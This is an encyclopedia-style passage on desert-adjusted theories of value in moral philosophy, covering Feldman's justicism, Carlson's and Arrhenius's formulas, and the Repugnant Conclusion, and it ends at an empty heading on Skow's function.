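# Desert-adjusted value: theories in which an outcome's worth depends on what people deserve, and how an agent could represent it

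## What desert is and how it enters the value of an outcome

In moral philosophy, a person's desert (stressed on the second syllable, as in "just deserts") is what they deserve because of something about them, whether or not any rule or law grants it. Desert-adjusted theories of value rank outcomes partly by desert. On these theories, how much a gain in someone's welfare improves the world, if at all, depends on whether the person deserved it. Two outcomes with the same total happiness can therefore differ in value because of who has the happiness and what those people did earlier. Philosophers developed detailed versions from the 1990s onwards, mostly to repair utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare.

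### The parts of a desert claim

A student who did excellent work in a course deserves a high grade. This claim has three parts: the person who deserves something (the student), what she deserves (the grade), and the feature that makes her deserve it (the quality of her work), which philosophers call the desert base. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where M is a way of treating S or a state of affairs.

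A fuller statement would also include who ought to supply the thing, how strongly the person deserves it, and when. The time at which someone deserves a thing can differ from the time they should receive it and from the time of the events that make them deserve it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a government has withheld too much tax from someone's pay all year and sends out refunds on 1 April. Throughout March, the taxpayer deserves to get a refund on 1 April because too much was withheld in the months before.

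People can deserve good, bad or neutral things. A very weak paper deserves an F, and a mediocre one deserves a C, which is hardly a reward or a penalty. Similarly, if people can deserve a level of welfare, one person may deserve to be happy, another to be unhappy, and a third to be somewhere in the middle. A theory that puts numbers on desert therefore needs positive numbers, negative numbers and zero.

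Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on an institution and its rules. A customer who bought a kettle with a written guarantee is entitled to a refund if the kettle is defective, and anyone can confirm this by reading the guarantee. But suppose a wealthy man leaves everything to a rich, vicious grandchild who never treated him with respect, and nothing to a poor, virtuous one who was always kind to him. The vicious grandchild is legally entitled to the fortune but doesn't deserve it. The other may well deserve a share despite having no legal claim to one. Similarly, an athlete who trains for years, at some sacrifice, deserves a chance to compete even if the competition is cancelled at the last minute and no rule entitles her to one. Desert also can't simply follow whatever rules are in force, since some rules are monstrous. Under the rules of a slave-holding society, strong and healthy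 slaves must work unpaid in the fields, but nobody deserves that for being strong and healthy.

Usefulness is also a poor guide to what people deserve. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick mentioned a reading of desert on which "he deserves a reward" means that rewarding him is expedient, because it will encourage him and others to do similar services. If that were right, utilitarians could account for desert without a new theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples. In one, a very popular man has done something nasty, but no one believes he is guilty. He deserves punishment, even though punishing him would do more harm than good because his admirers would think someone had framed him. In the other, which E. F. Carritt imagined in 1947, the authorities could stop a wave of cruel crimes by hanging an innocent man whom everyone believes guilty. The hanging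 might be highly expedient, but the man does not deserve it.

### The objection from justice

Dividing a consequentialist theory into two parts helps show where desert might enter it. The first part is an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others and by how much. An axiology alone doesn't determine which acts are right. Act consequentialism adds that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have led to a better outcome. An "outcome" here is the whole possible world that would be actual if the agent did the act, including everyone in it.

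Philosophers in this field usually assume that a number can represent a person's welfare level, meaning how well the person's life goes for them. On the simplest axiology, the best world is the one with the highest sum of these numbers. Combining this axiology with act consequentialism gives the standard form of utilitarianism.

Total welfare does not depend on who gets what. Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, illustrates this with apples. If apples measure welfare, giving Wlodek two and Ewa three is exactly as good as giving Wlodek five and Ewa none. The total also does not depend on what people deserve. If Smith and Jones each deserve 25 units of welfare, an outcome in which each gets 25 has the same total as one in which Smith gets 50 and Jones gets 0. A utilitarian therefore has no ground for preferring the first outcome, and if some act would give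 Smith 51 and Jones 0, a utilitarian must prefer that to either.

John Rawls made this indifference to distribution one of his main complaints against utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Feldman (1997), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, calls the objection from justice "the most profound moral objection to act utilitarianism" and offers a starker case. The Haves have always enjoyed a great deal of pleasure, using goods they stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots are decent people who have struggled and suffered all their lives. Someone now has extra goods and must give them all to one group or the other. By stipulation, either choice produces the same amount of pleasure, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one group over the other.

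One response is to give up consequentialism and recognise a separate duty to give people what they deserve. Philosophers can take this route even if they think it makes no sense to speak of the value of a whole possible world. The other response is to keep the rule "bring about the best outcome" and change the account of which outcome is best. In *How to adjust utility for desert*, Skow (2011) reasons that because it is better when people get what they deserve, the value of a world must depend both on how well off its people are and on how deserving they are.

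One of the simplest ways to include desert is to subtract from each person's welfare the distance between that welfare and the level the person deserves, then add up the results. Suppose Smith and Jones each deserve 25. When both have 25, the distances are zero and the outcome keeps its full value of 50. When Smith has 50 and Jones has 0, each is 25 units away from what he deserves, so Smith's life contributes 50 − 25 = 25 and Jones's contributes 0 − 25 = −25, for a total of 0. This breaks the tie, and an act consequentialist must choose the equal split. The formula has faults, but the theorist has to choose some formula, because including desert in the calculation is not enough by itself to break the tie. For example, multiplying each person's welfare by the level he deserves and adding the results gives 25 × 25 + 25 × 25 = 1,250 for the equal split and 50 × 25 + 0 × 25 = 1,250 for the unequal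 one.

The equal split ranks highest only because Smith and Jones are equally deserving. If Smith had deserved 50 and Jones 0, giving Smith everything would rank highest under the same subtraction. So the reply answers Rawls's complaint to the extent that distributions are bad because they don't match desert. Someone who thinks it is bad for Jones to be at 0 whatever he has done will want a different theory, or an addition to this one.

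The strategy would let consequentialists keep the idea that we ought never to deliberately make the world worse than it could be, while reaching judgments closer to ordinary opinion. Most people would say that a world where the virtuous prosper and the wicked suffer is better than a similar world where the reverse is true. Skarsaune attacks the strategy in *Deservingness Transfers*, but grants that it would otherwise be rather plausible.

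Most theories of this kind make the simplifying assumption that welfare is the only thing deserved that counts, although in ordinary life people also deserve grades, wages, gratitude and apologies. Suppose a man's neighbour accidentally tears up some of his plants. The man deserves an apology, but he cares about neither the yard nor the neighbour, so an apology would not make his life go better. On the usual assumption, the world is then no better if he gets one. Some defend this by saying that only moral desert bears on the value of a world, and that what people morally deserve is a level of welfare. Two numbers then describe each person for the theory's purposes: the welfare level w, which is how well the person's life goes, and the desert level d, which is how well it ought to go given what the person deserves.

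The second simplification is to treat the desert base as virtue. Skarsaune notes that most of these theorists say little about the base and follow an unofficial convention of calling it "virtue", a placeholder for something that may be more complicated. Other candidates include deeds, effort and past suffering. The convention does little harm when theorists are debating the shape of the formula, but it does more when someone needs to determine d for a particular person.

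### Happiness matched to virtue

The idea that happiness should go with virtue is much older than the formulas. In *The Ultimate Origin of Things* (1697), Leibniz defends the perfection of the universe against the objection that the worst often happens to the best people. He appeals to a "law of justice", under which each person shares in the perfection of the universe and has personal happiness in proportion to their virtue and to how far their will has contributed to the common good. He meant this as a description of how God has arranged things, over a period much longer than human records cover, and not as a policy for anyone else to carry out.

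In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant describes virtue as the worthiness to be happy. Virtue is the supreme good, because nothing else is good without it, but it is not the whole good. A perfectly rational and all-powerful being could not will that someone should need happiness, deserve it and go without it. The highest good of a possible world is therefore happiness "in exact proportion to morality". This closely resembles an axiology of desert, but Kant was not a consequentialist. He held that the moral law alone, and not the prospect of a better world, must determine the will. Kleingeld, in *Kant on 'Good', the Good, and the Duty to Promote the Highest*, points out that a duty to promote happiness in proportion to virtue seems to require us to act as moral judges of one another, which Kant thought impossible.

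W. D. Ross, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Right and the Good* (1930), comes closest to the modern theories. He held that four things are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure and justice. By justice he meant only the distribution of happiness in proportion to merit, not the payment of debts or the repair of injuries, which others also call justice (Feldman and Skow, *Notes to Desert*, 2020). Virtue, knowledge and pleasure are states of mind, while justice is a relation between virtue and pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he wavered over whether justice was a good or a duty, first listing it as a separate duty and then including it in the general duty to produce as much good as possible. The second position, taken alone, is that of desert-adjusted theorists, who hold that people getting what they deserve is part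 of what makes an outcome good and that we should promote it for that reason.

Ross did not go on to accept consequentialism. He thought that what we ought to do depends partly on "retrospective considerations", such as promises made or debts incurred, and that attention to consequences cannot replace them.

### Why desert raises the question of the past

Under a desert-adjusted theory, the agent still aims only at the best outcome, but what people did earlier affects how good an outcome is. This makes it useful to distinguish two ways of describing a situation. A *bare state* describes how things are now, leaving out how they came about. A *history*, also called a trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions up to now.

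Suppose two women, Ana and Berit, are patients in the same hospital. They are the same age and have the same illness, prospects and welfare level (10). The illness has destroyed their memories of adult life and left both with the same mild temper. Ana spent thirty years nursing the dying, while Berit spent thirty years cheating pensioners out of their savings. The hospital has a single course of a drug that would raise either woman's welfare by 5.

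Nothing relevant distinguishes the two women in the bare state. Whoever gets the drug, one mild-tempered patient ends up at 15 and the other at 10. The two outcomes differ only in which woman is at which level, so an impartial axiology based only on bare states must give them the same value. Now suppose that deeds are the desert base, and that Ana deserves a level of 20 and Berit a level of 5. By the rough subtraction used for Smith and Jones, treating Ana gives an outcome worth 15 and treating Berit gives one worth 5. That difference comes entirely from what the women did years ago, so no function of the bare state alone can reproduce it.

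The example depends on the choice of base. If people deserve things only for their present character, Ana and Berit are now equally deserving, because the memory loss removes any difference in character between them. A description of the present that included character would then be enough. (Feldman's Haves and Have Nots mix past deeds with present character, since the Haves stole in the past and are also cruel now.) In most real cases the past leaves traces such as scars, reputations and court files, and an observer can often infer the deed from them. But if deeds are the base, the traces are only evidence, and a forged file that credited Berit with Ana's career would not make Berit any more deserving.

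An axiology that ranks whole possible worlds avoids this difficulty, because a possible world includes its past. Ana's thirty years of nursing belong both to the world in which she gets the drug and to the world in which Berit does. The difficulty arises for an agent that compares outcomes using only a description of the present and what will follow from it. Such an agent must either evaluate entire histories or use an augmented state, which is a bare state plus a summary of the history.

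## Feldman's desert-adjusted utilitarianism

Fred Feldman used the case of the Haves and the Have Nots against utilitarianism, but he is a utilitarian himself and wanted to save the view. In two 1995 papers, reprinted in a 1997 book, he kept the rule that we should bring about the best outcome and changed how we count pleasure and pain. He called the new theory of value "justicism". Most later formulas are attempts to repair it.

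### How the adjustment works

In ordinary hedonism, the value of an episode of pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration. In Feldman's theory, as Arrhenius sets it out in *Desert as Fit*, the value of an episode depends on how much pleasure or pain the person receives in it and how much they deserve in it. The value of an outcome is the sum of these adjusted values across all its episodes, and the right act is the one whose outcome has the highest sum. Feldman wrote in terms of pleasure mainly for simplicity, and the theory works equally well with welfare. What a person deserves depends on, among other things, their past conduct, their past efforts and how much they have already enjoyed or suffered.

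Feldman's six principles describe how positive desert (deserving some pleasure), negative desert (deserving some pain) and neutral desert (deserving neither) change the value of what a person receives.

| Recipient's desert | Goodness of pleasure | Badness of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1. Desert enhances it | 4. Desert enhances it |
| Negative | 2. Desert mitigates it | 5. Desert mitigates it |
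| Neutral | 3. No change | 6. No change |

*Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, by Feit and Kershnar, quotes an example from Feldman in which someone who deserves 10 units of pleasure and receives 10 adds 20 units of value to the world. Feldman also drew a curve for a person who deserves 100 units, on which receiving 100 is worth 200 and receiving nothing is worth −50. The curve flattens beyond 100 because each unit above what the person deserves adds less value to the world than the one before.

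The word "mitigates" can be read in two ways for people with negative desert, and Feldman discussed both. On the milder reading, a wicked person's pleasures and pains are neither good nor bad. On the stronger reading, their pleasure can make the world worse and their pain can make it better.

### The Haves, the Have Nots and the surgeon

Either reading breaks the tie between the Haves and the Have Nots. Suppose the extra goods would give 10 units of pleasure to whichever group gets them, and the Have Nots deserve 10. Giving the goods to the Have Nots is then worth 20, while giving them to the Haves is worth zero or less. The group that loses out will also be disappointed, and by the fourth and fifth principles that disappointment is worse if it falls on the Have Nots. This case is easy, though, because every plausible ground of desert favors the Have Nots.

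Some utilitarians would not want Feldman's adjustment for desert. In *Utilitarianism, Hedonism and Desert, by Fred Feldman*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, the reviewer complains that Feldman panders to common-sense morality for too little gain, since his adjusted total can rank one outcome above another that contains more pleasure.

The organ transplant case is harder. In Baumann's retelling of Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants and could save them by killing one healthy person for the organs. Because five lives contain more pleasure than one, utilitarianism seems to require the killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman suggested that his theory could handle this case too.

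Whether the adjustment helps depends on what the six people deserve. Suppose each deserves 100 units of pleasure, and gets 100 by living and none by dying. On Feldman's curve, killing the healthy person gives five lives worth 200 and one worth −50, for a total of 950. Refraining gives one life worth 200 and five worth −50, for a total of −50. So when everyone is equally deserving, the adjustment makes the problem worse, because it raises the margin in favour of killing from 400, counting only pleasure, to 1,000.

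To get the ordinary verdict, Feldman needs the six to differ in desert. He has some basis for this, because he counts rights and legitimate claims among the things that affect desert, and only the healthy person has a right to the organs. But if the five had neutral desert, their pleasure would still count at face value, so killing would score 450 and refraining 200. Refraining scores higher only if a patient's pleasure counts for less than half its face value, which is hard to justify when the patients have done nothing wrong. In *Readjusting Utility for Justice*, Cooley (2000) reaches a similar conclusion about the theory as a whole, arguing that it may escape the exact counterexamples that troubled older forms of utilitarianism, but that versions of them still defeat it.

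### Merit and fit

Feldman's valuations also conflict with his own principles. He assigns a value of −49 to a life in which someone deserves 100 units of pleasure but receives only 1. Elsewhere he assigns a value of two billion billion to a world of a billion billion people who each deserve and receive 1 unit, so each life is worth 2. By the third principle, 1 unit is worth 1 if the recipient deserves nothing. The value of the same unit of pleasure therefore goes from 1 to 2 to −49 as the recipient's desert rises from 0 to 1 to 100.

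The first principle rules this out. In Arrhenius's exact formulation, if two lives contain the same positive amount of pleasure and neither person has negative desert, the more deserving person's life is worth more. The value should therefore have kept rising as desert increased.

Persson (1997), in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, found two ideas in the theory. On the *merit idea*, the same pleasure is worth more the more deserving its recipient is. On the *fit idea*, value depends on how close people come to getting what they deserve. When a very deserving person gets a great deal, the outcome has high value on both ideas, which is why the figure of 200 looks natural. If that person gets a single unit, that unit is especially valuable on the merit idea, but on the fit idea the outcome is worse because the person is 99 units short of what they deserve.

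The two ideas also give different results when someone already has more than they deserve. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith deserves 10 units of welfare and has none, while Jones deserves 20 and has 100. We can give either of them another 10. A simple merit formula, which multiplies each person's welfare by what they deserve, adds 10 × 10 = 100 if Smith gets the welfare and 10 × 20 = 200 if Jones does, so giving it to Jones comes out better even though he already has five times what he deserves. If we subtract from each person's welfare its distance from the level they deserve, helping Smith adds 20 and helping Jones adds nothing, because his extra welfare and the extra distance cancel out.

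Feldman's six principles mostly express merit. The −49 expresses fit, and so does his remark that it is not so good when someone who deserves pain gets more or less of it than they deserve. Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, suggests that in Feldman's actual view, positive desert enhances a pleasure only when the person gets roughly what they deserve. This removes the contradiction but requires giving up the first principle as Feldman stated it. Persson considered merit, fit and a combination of the two, and rejected all three, partly because they leave out the comparisons between people that justice involves.

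Carlson found a further problem, which is more damaging for a theory meant to answer Rawls. Feldman's theory can fail to prefer an equal split when there is too little for everyone, which is when distribution tends to matter most. Suppose two people each deserve 100 units, but there are only 100 to share. Giving everything to one of them is worth 150, which is 200 for the person who gets what they deserve minus 50 for the person who gets nothing. An equal split is better only if each person's 50 units are worth more than 75. Carlson reads Feldman's graph as valuing 50 units at about 60, for a total of about 120. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne reads the value as 75, which produces a tie. Feldman does get the egalitarian answer when there is plenty, because the curve flattens above 100 and the surplus adds more value when it goes to someone who has less than they deserve. Carlson and Arrhenius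 both designed their replacement formulas to avoid the problem with scarcity.

The two principles on neutral desert lead to the same kind of problem. If two people deserve neither pleasure nor pain, and one gets +10 while the other gets −10, the values cancel out, so the outcome is just as good as one in which both get the zero they deserve. Arrhenius reports in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics* (2003) that Feldman later conceded that he had formulated these two principles confusedly.

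### The Repugnant Conclusion

Feldman chose the −49 deliberately, because he needed a figure like it to solve a problem about population size that Derek Parfit raised in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The problem affects *totalism*, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the values its inhabitants receive. Suppose world A contains ten billion people who enjoy 100 units of pleasure each, for a total of a trillion. World Z contains a billion billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each. Its total is a million times larger, so a totalist who just counts pleasure must call Z better. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the general claim that, for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

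Feldman (1995), in *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, wanted to avoid this while remaining a totalist. He assumed that everyone starts out deserving 100 units because they are a person, and that this level changes only as people do wrong, suffer harm or receive more than their fair share. Everyone in Z then gets a hundredth of what they deserve, and each life is worth −49, so Z gets worse as its population grows. Each of the ten billion lives in World A, where everyone gets what they deserve, is worth 200.

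Feldman used the flattening curve to handle the opposite extreme. Once a person has vastly more pleasure than they deserve, further pleasure adds almost nothing to the value of the world. If we simply added up pleasure, a world containing one person with slightly more than a billion billion units of it would be better than even Z. Feldman guessed that, adjusted for desert, this world might be worth about 1,000.

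Feldman argued that we shouldn't kill the people in Z, even though his theory implies that a life with 1 unit makes the world worse, because they already exist and killing them would give them even less of what they deserve. On his figures, the life of a person who deserves 100 units has a value of −49 with 1 unit and −50 with none. This argument doesn't apply to deciding whether to create such people. His theory implies that it is better not to create them, even though they would be glad to be alive.

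A critic can also stipulate that the people in Z deserve only 1 unit each. Each life is then worth 2, and Z is the better world after all. Feldman answered that since people start out deserving 100 units, something would have to bring them down to 1, and he used a game to show how much value the world would lose as a result. A player who inflicts pain on a deserving person loses half that amount in desert, and the world loses twice that amount in value. To fall from 100 to 1, a player must inflict 198 units of pain, which lowers the world's value by 396. Feldman's rules support a stronger reply than he gave. A deserving victim gains one unit of desert for each unit of pain, twice what the attacker loses, so cruelty among the players raises their total desert and can't bring all of them down to 1. The other way to reach 1 is to enjoy 99 units of deserved pleasure first. But people who have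 done that and then receive 1 more have had 100 units each, and Feldman was happy to call their world extraordinarily good.

This defence depends on the starting level of 100. Feit and Kershnar point out that the inhabitants of Z needn't be persons and could be creatures that deserve, and get, a tiny amount of welfare. Feldman restricted his theory to people just to keep the puzzle simple, and Vessel (2021), in *Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism, People, and Animals*, has since applied it to animals, so it is hard to dismiss such creatures as irrelevant. One could accept that a vast enough population of them would be better than A because it contains no injustice. Feit and Kershnar find this implausible and prefer to say that each additional life of this kind adds less value to the world than the last, so that the total never rises above a certain limit. That avoids the conclusion but gives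 up totalism, which Feldman had hoped to keep.

Arrhenius argued in 2003 that it isn't clear whether Feldman's theory avoids even Parfit's original conclusion. Much depends on whether a pleasure that falls far short of what someone deserves is bad for the world or merely less good than it would otherwise be. If it is merely less good, every life in Z still adds value, and a large enough Z is better than A. If it is bad, the value of a life still rises from −49 at 1 unit to 200 at 100 units. Arrhenius assumes, as Feldman seems to, that it rises without a jump, so it must cross zero. Suppose, for illustration, that it rises in a straight line from −50 at 0 units. It then reaches zero at 20 units, and a life with 21 units is worth 2.5. Just over 800 billion people at that level, each with about a fifth of what they deserve, would outweigh the ten billion in A. This is easier to accept than Parfit's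 original conclusion, because 21 units is well above a life barely worth living.

A worse consequence of giving mildly good lives negative value is that creating one person in torment can be better than creating many people whose lives are worth living. Suppose that adding one person who deserves 100 units but lives in torment has a value of −1,000. Adding 21 people who deserve 100 and get 1 has a value of −1,029, so it would be better to create the tormented person. The same result holds for any worse torment if the group is large enough. Arrhenius concluded that the theory is not convincing as an account of the value of populations.

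Feit and Kershnar, who tentatively accept Feldman's solution, defend a similar but smaller result, that a world with one inhabitant who deserves 20 units and gets 1 may be worse than a world with one inhabitant who deserves nothing and gets nothing. They suggest that this sounds wrong because we confuse what is good for the inhabitant with what makes the world good. The distinction is fair, but a lot depends on it when the choice is between torment and 21 tolerable lives.

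### Deserved suffering

On the stronger reading of Feldman's principles, a wicked person's deserved pain can make the world better. Thomas Hurka objected that this makes such pain purely good, so we ought to feel only pleasure when someone suffers a deserved punishment. He thinks it more fitting to feel satisfaction that justice is being done, tempered by pain at the suffering. His own view, explained in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (Hurka 2014), allows for both feelings because desert gives a combination of states value in addition to the values of its parts. The criminal's pain remains bad, and the match between the pain and the crime is a separate good.

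Arrhenius does not find the objection decisive. He replies, first, that our attitudes can respond to what is good or bad for people as well as to what is good or bad for the world. Feldman can therefore be sorry that the criminal suffers, because suffering is bad for the criminal, and still hold that the world is better for it. Second, Feldman can deny that we should have any attitude to the pain by itself. On his theory, the basic bearer of value is the combination of what someone feels and what they deserve, and the value of the feeling alone is undetermined. The first reply seems better, because if Feldman had only the second, someone who knew only that a stranger was in agony would have no reason yet to be sorry.

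Arrhenius adds that the number of bearers of value makes no difference to how outcomes rank. We can always subtract the pleasure in a life from the life's total value and treat the remainder as the contribution of desert. The life that deserves 100 and gets 1 then divides into 1 for the pleasure and −50 for the mismatch. A life that deserves and gets 1 divides into 1 + 1, and a life that deserves and gets 100 divides into 100 + 100, so, oddly, a perfect match is worth a hundred times more in the second life. Someone who thinks that perfect justice has the same value for everybody could instead multiply the pleasure by 2 in both cases, but multiplication would make every life without pleasure worth zero, and Feldman assigns −50 to the life that deserves 100 and gets nothing.

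## Formulas for the value of welfare given what is deserved

Feldman set out his theory in prose and graphs, but later writers mostly use explicit formulas. Such a formula assigns a value V to every combination of a welfare level w and a desert level d, and the value of an outcome is the sum of V over everyone in it. A life can be written as a pair (w, d), so (1, 100) represents someone who gets 1 unit of welfare and deserves 100. Too many functions fit the general ideas, a problem Skow calls "an embarrassment of riches", so a theorist needs further tests to choose among them.

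### Multiplying and subtracting

The simplest merit formula, V = w × d, multiplies a person's welfare by what they deserve. It wrongly favours helping Jones, who already has five times what he deserves, over Smith, who has nothing. More generally, because each person's multiplier never changes, the formula implies that the best way to divide any stock of welfare is to give all of it to the most deserving person, even if Jones deserves 20 and Smith deserves 19. Negative numbers are also a problem, since a wicked person who deserves −10 and has a welfare of −10 adds 100 to the value of the world, as much as a good person who deserves 10 and has 10.

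The formula V = w − |d − w| takes a person's welfare, w, and subtracts its distance from the welfare they deserve, d. It gives the right answer about Jones. Up to the deserved level, V equals 2w − d, so each unit of welfare adds 2 units of value. Beyond that level, V equals d, so further welfare adds nothing.

The formula has problems on both the sloped stretch below the deserved level and the flat stretch above it. Suppose two people each deserve 10 and there are 10 units to share. The total value is 0 + 0 = 0 if each gets 5, 4 − 4 = 0 if one gets 7 and the other 3, and 10 − 10 = 0 if one gets everything. The formula therefore gives no reason to divide welfare equally between equally deserving people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes as a point against it. The flat stretch is worse for a theory of desert. A man who deserves −10 contributes −10 whether he suffers as he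 deserves or enjoys a thousand units. The formula therefore assigns no value to preventing the wicked from prospering, although the judgment that this has value is one of the main attractions of desert-adjusted theories.

### Carlson's conditions and his formula

In *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, Carlson proposed two conditions that a theory must meet to answer the objection from justice. The matching-total condition is that, when the welfare available equals the total that people deserve, giving each person what they deserve must be better than any other division. A theory that violates this condition sometimes allows one person to have too much and another too little, with no gain in total welfare to justify it. The equal-division condition is that, when everyone deserves the same amount, an equal division of any total must be better than any unequal division of it.

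The subtraction formula meets the matching-total condition, because if everyone has what they deserve, moving a unit from one person to another lowers the total value by 2. But it violates the equal-division condition, as the example with 10 units showed. Feldman's theory violates both conditions, and so does an alternative that Peter Vallentyne worked out without endorsing, because it keeps Feldman's principles about people who deserve neither pleasure nor pain.

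Carlson offered a formula of his own:

- V = d + (w − d)ᵏ if w is at least d, where k is between 0 and 1
- V = d − (d − w)ᵐ if w is less than d, where m is greater than 1

Someone who gets exactly what they deserve contributes d. A surplus adds value at a falling rate, while a shortfall removes value at a rising rate. This favours equality. Suppose k = ½ and m = 2, and we again divide 10 units between two people who each deserve 10. An equal split is worth 2 × (10 − 25) = −30, while giving everything to one of them is worth 10 + (10 − 100) = −80. An equal split is also better when there is more than enough for both. With 28 units, 14 each is worth 24, while 18 for one and 10 for the other is worth about 22.8.

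The formula fails when people are very close to what they deserve. Suppose the two people get 10.5 and 9.5. The surplus of half a unit adds √0.5, or about 0.71, but the shortfall of half a unit subtracts only 0.5² = 0.25. The total is about 20.46, more than the 20 from giving both exactly what they deserve. This violates both of Carlson's conditions, and it happens for every permitted k and m, because raising a fraction to a power below 1 makes it larger and raising it to a power above 1 makes it smaller. If the gaps are exactly 1, the two divisions have equal value.

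Carlson acknowledges this in a footnote, where he assumes that welfare and desert always come in whole numbers and suggests replacing a gap of 1 with a slightly larger number such as 1.1. Whether this works depends on the unit of welfare, which is arbitrary. If we measure the same two lives in units a tenth of the size, both people deserve 100 and they get 105 and 95. The formula now gives about 177 for the unequal division and 200 for the equal one, so the ranking has reversed although nothing about either person has changed.

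### Arrhenius's additive theory

Arrhenius starts from general principles and leaves the exact formula open. He splits the value of a life into two parts, V = w + F(w, d). The first part counts welfare at face value. The second, F, is the value of the fit between what the person gets and what they deserve. Two principles govern F, and both compare only people with the same desert level:

- *Closeness.* The smaller the distance between w and d, the higher F is, and equal distances above and below d have the same F.
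- *Urgency.* A step of a given size towards the deserved level raises F more the further away the person starts.

For someone who deserves 10, for example, going from 3 to 4 raises F more than going from 4 to 5.

The symmetry in the closeness principle may seem wrong, since a unit too much seems better than a unit too little. Arrhenius replies that the welfare part already accounts for this. The lives (4, 3) and (2, 3) have the same F, but the first contains two more units of welfare and is worth more overall. People who think a surplus is no injustice, perhaps because they are thinking of needs, can hold F constant above the deserved level. The theory then no longer favours dividing a surplus equally.

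Both of Carlson's conditions follow. When people divide a fixed total of welfare, the welfare parts add up to the same number however they divide it, so only F affects which division is best. Each person's F is highest when they get exactly what they deserve, so if the total allows everyone to get exactly that, that division is best.

For the equal-division condition, suppose two people both deserve d, one is at x − e, the other is at x, and there are e units left to give.

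1. Giving the units to the poorer person puts both at x. Giving them to the richer person puts one at x + e and leaves the other at x − e.
2. If either gift would bring its recipient closer to d, the urgency principle applies. The poorer person starts further away, so the gift to that person raises F more, and the equal division is better.
3. If both people have too much, the same reasoning works with e units to take away. One starts at x + e and the other at x, and taking from the richer person raises F more.
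4. In the remaining cases d is within half of e from x. Then x is at least as close to d as either x + e or x − e, and strictly closer than one of them, so the closeness principle settles the matter.

In Arrhenius's example, two people deserve 10, one has 3 and the other has nothing, and there are 3 units to give. The theory ranks 3 and 3 above 6 and 0. He extends the result to larger groups by averaging two people's welfare at a time. Welfare levels of 10, 8, 6 and 4 become 9, 9, 5 and 5, and then 7 for everyone, and each step is an improvement. With three people this procedure may never finish, because averaging pairs can't turn 1, 0 and 0 into exact thirds. The result still holds, because we can add an imaginary fourth person who already has the average, level all four, and then remove the fourth.

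### The quadratic example function

Many functions satisfy the two principles. One with convenient numbers, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, is the *quadratic example function*:

V(w, d) = w − 0.05(w − d)²

Here F is −0.05 times the square of the gap. In Arrhenius's example, giving each person 3 units makes the total of F −4.9, while giving one person 6 and the other 0 makes it −5.8, so the equal split is better. In the case of Smith and Jones, raising Smith, who deserves 10, from 0 to 10 makes the world better by 15, while raising Jones, who deserves 20, from 100 to 110 makes it worse by 75.

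Jones's case shows the function's most contentious feature, which is that V falls once w exceeds d + 10. Each extra unit of welfare adds 1, but the penalty for exceeding what is deserved grows with the gap. For someone who deserves 20, V is 20 at a welfare level of 20, 25 at 30, 20 at 40, and −20 at 60.

The same arithmetic means that the best level for one person considered alone is d + 10 rather than d. A person who deserves −10 contributes −10 if they get −10 and −5 if they get 0, so leniency is better here. Someone who deserves −30 is best at −20. Whether or not the coefficient is 0.05, a very small surplus is worth having whenever the penalty for it is negligible, because of the welfare it adds. Exact desert is best when the total is fixed, because one person's surplus then comes out of someone else's share.

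Arrhenius suggests that a reasonable theory should also count every increase in a person's welfare as an improvement, however much the person already has. He expects this to appeal to anyone who would not waste welfare that somebody could enjoy. The quadratic example function violates this requirement when welfare exceeds d + 10. Committed retributivists, who think that wrongdoers ought to suffer, would welcome the violation, since they deny that giving more welfare to a vicious person who already has too much is an improvement.

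A function can satisfy the requirement together with the closeness and urgency principles, but this limits the value of helping people who have less than they deserve. Above the deserved level, an extra unit of welfare must reduce fit by less than one unit, or it would not be an improvement. By symmetry, each unit of shortfall also reduces fit by less than one unit. Giving a unit of welfare to someone who falls short of what they deserve is therefore worth less than 2, even if that person deserves great happiness and lives in agony. Anyone who wants to give such a person more weight must abandon the symmetry or accept that some welfare makes the world worse.

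### Equal gaps or equal proportions

Arrhenius's two principles do not compare people who deserve different amounts, but any complete formula has to. The quadratic example function and Carlson's formula both measure poor fit only by the size of the gap between the welfare a person has and the welfare they deserve. Arrhenius has two objections to this.

One concerns proportion. Suppose we can give one unit either to (1, 2) or to (99, 100). Each person is one unit short, so the gain is the same, 1 on Carlson's formula and 1.05 on the quadratic one. But the first person has half of what they deserve and the second has 99 per cent, and many people would help the first. Similarly, if two people deserve 8 and 4 and there are 6 units to share, the quadratic example function is highest when they get 5 and 1, which leaves each 3 short and is worth 5.1. Giving them 4 and 2, half of what each deserves,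 is worth 5.0.

His other objection, which he calls "quite shattering", concerns changes in desert. The lives (10, 10) and (10, 20) have the same welfare, but it fits desert less well in the second, so the quadratic example function gives them values of 10 and 5. With k = ½ and m = 2, Carlson's formula gives 10 and −80. We could therefore improve the world just by making a good person less good. A defender might reply that what people deserve is fixed, perhaps because they deserve it simply as persons, but then virtue and effort couldn't affect desert, and most desert theorists think they do.

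Measuring fit by proportion also raises problems. In a rough version, the next unit of welfare should go to whoever has the smallest fraction of what they deserve. Arrhenius tests this with pairs of numbers giving what a person has and what they deserve. Between (1, 100) and (0, 1), the unit goes to the second person, who has none of what they deserve, although the first has a hundredth of it and is 99 units short. Between (−0.9, 0.1) and (1, 100), it goes to the first person, who is only one unit short, because −0.9 divided by 0.1 is −9. If people deserve zero, the fraction is undefined. Arrhenius found no compromise between gaps and proportions that he was willing to defend, and kept the weaker principles.

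### Skow's logarithmic function

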